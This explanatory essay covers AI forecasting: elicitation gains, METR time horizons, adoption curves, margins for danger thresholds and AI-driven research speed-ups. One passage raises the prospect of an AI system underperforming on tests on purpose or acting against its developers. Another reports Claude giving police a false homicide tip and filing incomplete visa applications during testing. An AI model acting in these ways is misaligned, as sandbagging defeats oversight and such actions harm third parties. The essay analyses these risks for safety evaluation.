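Suppose the measured horizon grows eightfold in a year, or three doublings, with better elicitation contributing a factor of 2 and better models the other factor of 4. Someone who extends the eightfold trend and multiplies by another 2 for next year's scaffolds counts the gains from elicitation twice, and will expect each threshold four months too early.

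The g in the formula should therefore cover only the gain beyond what the trend already includes. A new technique that appears at the usual pace adds nothing to the forecast, but an unusually good one adds to it, as does a large effort on a model that METR tested only lightly. According to Starace, METR spent two or three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in the original time-horizon paper and did less for the rest.

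### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Another way to avoid mixing up models and methods is to make separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and agents with a lot, as Pimpale and colleagues did in 2025. Starace reports that their figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, were 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Two forecasters who agreed about the model could therefore differ by 29 points if they assumed different levels of elicitation.

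On this benchmark, at least, the difference shrank with later models. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 100-line scaffold scored within 5 points of Anthropic's own. A forecaster who carried the 29-point difference forward to Sonnet 4 would have set the low forecast much too low, the high one much too high, or both. The comparison is imperfect, because the 100-line scaffold may be better than what counted as low elicitation for the older model. The narrowing also holds only for coding. On the harder GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold still changed scores by up to 28 points in 2026.

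It is safer to forecast which company will have the best agent than what that agent will score. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made a model's score harder to predict but left the ranking of the models stable.

Either kind of forecast still has to be translated from tests to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 4 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months. The delay would be longer if the internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations, as Naam says OpenAI's did between June and October.

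Procurement rules and reluctant customers can't explain much of that difference, since these companies were using their own models. More of it probably comes from how their work differs from METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. METR also sets its horizons by comparing agents with newcomers to a project, whereas experienced staff already know the project.

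### How many years adoption takes

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The logistic curve is the simplest description of this pattern. If A is the share of firms that have adopted AI by time t, then

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which half have adopted and k is the growth rate per year. The quantity ln(A / (1 − A)) rises by k every year. It is −2.2 when adoption is 10% and +2.2 when adoption is 90%, so the rise from one to the other takes about 4.4/k years.

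The Census Bureau's surveys give a rough value for k. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in about eleven months, which implies a k of 0.48 and a rise from 10% to 90% in about nine years. On this curve, 90% of firms would use AI by the middle of 2033. Electric motors spread more slowly, going from just under 5% of factory power to half in about two decades, which implies a k of roughly 0.15 and a rise from 10% to 90% in about 30 years.

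The date in 2033 assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If half of them never do, the same two survey results imply a k of 0.66, and adoption will reach 45% of firms, or 90% of the ceiling, early in 2030. The data so far fit both curves. Similarly, METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

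These dates are for firms that use AI at all. A bank that uses it to draft one newsletter counts as an adopter, so the adoption overhang, which also includes shallow use by adopters, will last longer than the curve suggests. But if a better product raised k from 0.5 to 0.7, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in 6.3 years instead of 8.8. For an economist, those two and a half years matter far more than the four months gained from doubling a model's time horizon.

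### What forecasters got wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Some forecasts were Todd's own, and others came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
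|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
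| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting errors concern what models can do. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030 and says the actual result came more than three years early. Researchers did worse in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people in AI. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years.

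Forecasters also underestimated adoption, but by less. They predicted that AI's share of work tasks would be 4%, and it was 5.7%. If that share grows at a k of 0.5, as the share of firms using AI roughly does, adoption was about nine months ahead of the forecast.

Misjudging elicitation was probably a minor reason that Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 points too low. Benchmark scores rise when testers get more out of a model as well as when models improve, but the AI Security Institute gained only 12 points on FrontierMath by allowing ten times as many tokens. Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the estimates were halfway between the old trend and the new one. That mistake was about how fast new models would improve, rather than about any of the three gaps.

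Most forecasters were right about GDP and jobs even though they were badly wrong about the models. This could happen if adoption is the bottleneck, since in the 100-task example, when a model can do ten more tasks, people use it for only two more. It could also happen if, as Patel argues, the abilities that improved were not the ones firms need. Todd's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it includes no forecast of product overhang.

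### Why danger thresholds need margins

A company may promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. But a test can establish only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the company has to act before a measured score reaches that level. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

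METR has published guidelines for getting closer to a model's full ability without trying everything. Testers first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. They then study its failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. Testers must fix these or count the attempt as a success.
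- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers make a serious effort to overcome these on the practice tasks but leave any that remain in the final test.
- Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix for one task but may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step, for example, may run out of tokens. Testers may either treat these as spurious or try to fix them on the practice tasks.

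The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests that another team check this later by trying to beat the result. It calls its guidelines informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

The date arithmetic gives a rough size for the margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of H hours, other people may multiply the tested horizon by g, and the next test is m months away. The company should then act when the measured horizon reaches

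H / (g × 2^(m/D))

If H is 40 hours, g is 2, and m and D are both 4 months, the company should act at 10 hours. If it tests every 8 months instead, it should act at 5 hours.

Choosing g is hard because nobody can know how much a method that doesn't exist yet would add. A 14-fold increase like the one in the buffer-overflow example would make most thresholds useless, though that increase was in a success rate and can't be applied directly to a time horizon. H also has to be low enough to measure. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger level is a month of human work, or 160 hours, the same fourfold margin would put the alarm at 40 hours, which METR can't measure reliably.

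The right margin also depends on who might use the ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, testers only have to be better than the likely attackers. A company can give testers that advantage by providing versions without safety training and letting them fine-tune, as long as nobody steals the weights. Outperforming human attackers isn't enough if the AI system itself might act against its developers, because it might use abilities that no human tester could bring out, or it might do badly in tests on purpose.

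### Users who don't wait for the market

Economic forecasts depend on the typical user, whereas forecasts of misuse depend on the most capable user who wants to do harm. In the 100-task example, the typical firm uses only 15 of the tasks. An attacker can find a latent ability, write a crude script for it and use it the same day, without waiting for a company to sell a product or an office to reorganize.

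AI laboratories are in a similar position. They can use models they haven't released and build the tools their researchers want, without waiting for outside buyers. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much this speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

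The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). At that rate, two years of progress at the old pace would take about 14 months. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

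They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, though their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. By then, as they define it, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

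All of this depends heavily on one investigation with wide error margins. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could also measure only work with clear answers, and Naam's comparison suggests that AI is much weaker at research without them.

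Anthropic's own statements point in the same direction, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes its stock-market filing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. From METR's report, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.)

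The share of roofers and banks using AI hardly matters to a forecast of danger from an AI laboratory, because it doesn't delay the laboratory's own use of AI. It might affect how much money the laboratory can raise.

### What a halt in training would leave growing

Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of leading models, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies stopped training new models but could still sell and lightly fine-tune existing ones, the model in the 100-task example would stay at about 80 tasks. Cheaper computing might add a few by making larger token budgets feasible.

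If the development of new models halted, the number of tasks AI is used for could still rise from 15 to 80. Most of that growth would come from adoption and would take years. Companies would keep selling AI and reorganizing around it, so the halt would cost the economy much less in its first years than the current pace of model improvement might suggest.

If product teams no longer had to rebuild for a new model every few months, the product overhang would probably close within a year or two for the tasks people wanted most. Discoveries would still enlarge it occasionally.

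The elicitation overhang would shrink, since no new model would refill it. Researchers would finally have time to explore a leading model thoroughly, and their lower bounds would get closer to what it can really do. Attackers would have the same time. If the halt lasts m months and better elicitation multiplies the horizon by g during it, the world ends up behind the old trend by

m − D × log₂(g) months

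If the horizon doubles every four months, a twelve-month halt in which elicitation doubles it delays capabilities by eight months. An eightfold gain would cancel the delay. A gain that large seems unlikely for coding, where better scaffolds have recently added little. In a longer halt, the gains would run out once people had found everything the models could do.

Research could also continue during a halt. Laboratories could keep buying chips and use existing models to design better training methods, then use both in the first training run afterwards. How much progress they could store up depends on whether small experiments are enough to find good methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is unsure whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing. Davidson thinks a roughly twofold speed-up without a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest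 doubts, but that a shortage of computing could still appear later. Some methods may also work only at a larger scale, and laboratories couldn't discover or test those during a halt.

To delay dangerous capabilities, the agreement would therefore have to cover research and chips as well as large training runs. A halt in training is more effective on its own if the aim is to give society time to adapt, because it stops new capabilities from arriving while adoption catches up.

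### Whether harm also needs adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a capability still in the laboratory hasn't harmed anyone. They hold that risks arise at deployment, so their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, concludes that society has many chances to intervene after a model exists.

Their evidence from medicine supports this for harms that require many users. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but often for harmless tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors also face malpractice suits and professional rules. If the fear is that hospitals will hand diagnosis to an unreliable system, slow adoption gives regulators years to respond.

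The objection is much weaker when one user is enough to cause harm. An attacker who uses a model against a hospital's computers has deployed it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's statement remains true, but the attacker faces none of the barriers that slow adoption by hospitals. The attacker still needs access to a model and a vulnerable target, and the hospital can use AI to repair its systems first, but these obstacles come from security rather than slow adoption. Slow adoption may even help the attacker if the hospital takes two years to approve a tool that would have found its weak points.

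A model can also affect the public before any outside firm adopts it. In October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had given police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. The harms were small, and Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

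Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI can't remove limits that lie outside it, even if AI learns to improve itself. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. A 1.7-fold speed-up falls well short of successful self-improvement, because people still direct the research. It would support their view if progress at Anthropic slowed over the next year because experiments needed more chips or people couldn't review the results fast enough. METR found no obvious bottleneck of this kind for the coming year.

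They also say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one without the other. Someone could therefore expect firms to take until the 2030s to adopt AI and still think a laboratory might automate its own research in 2027. In that case, forecasters would get almost no warning from GDP and employment figures.
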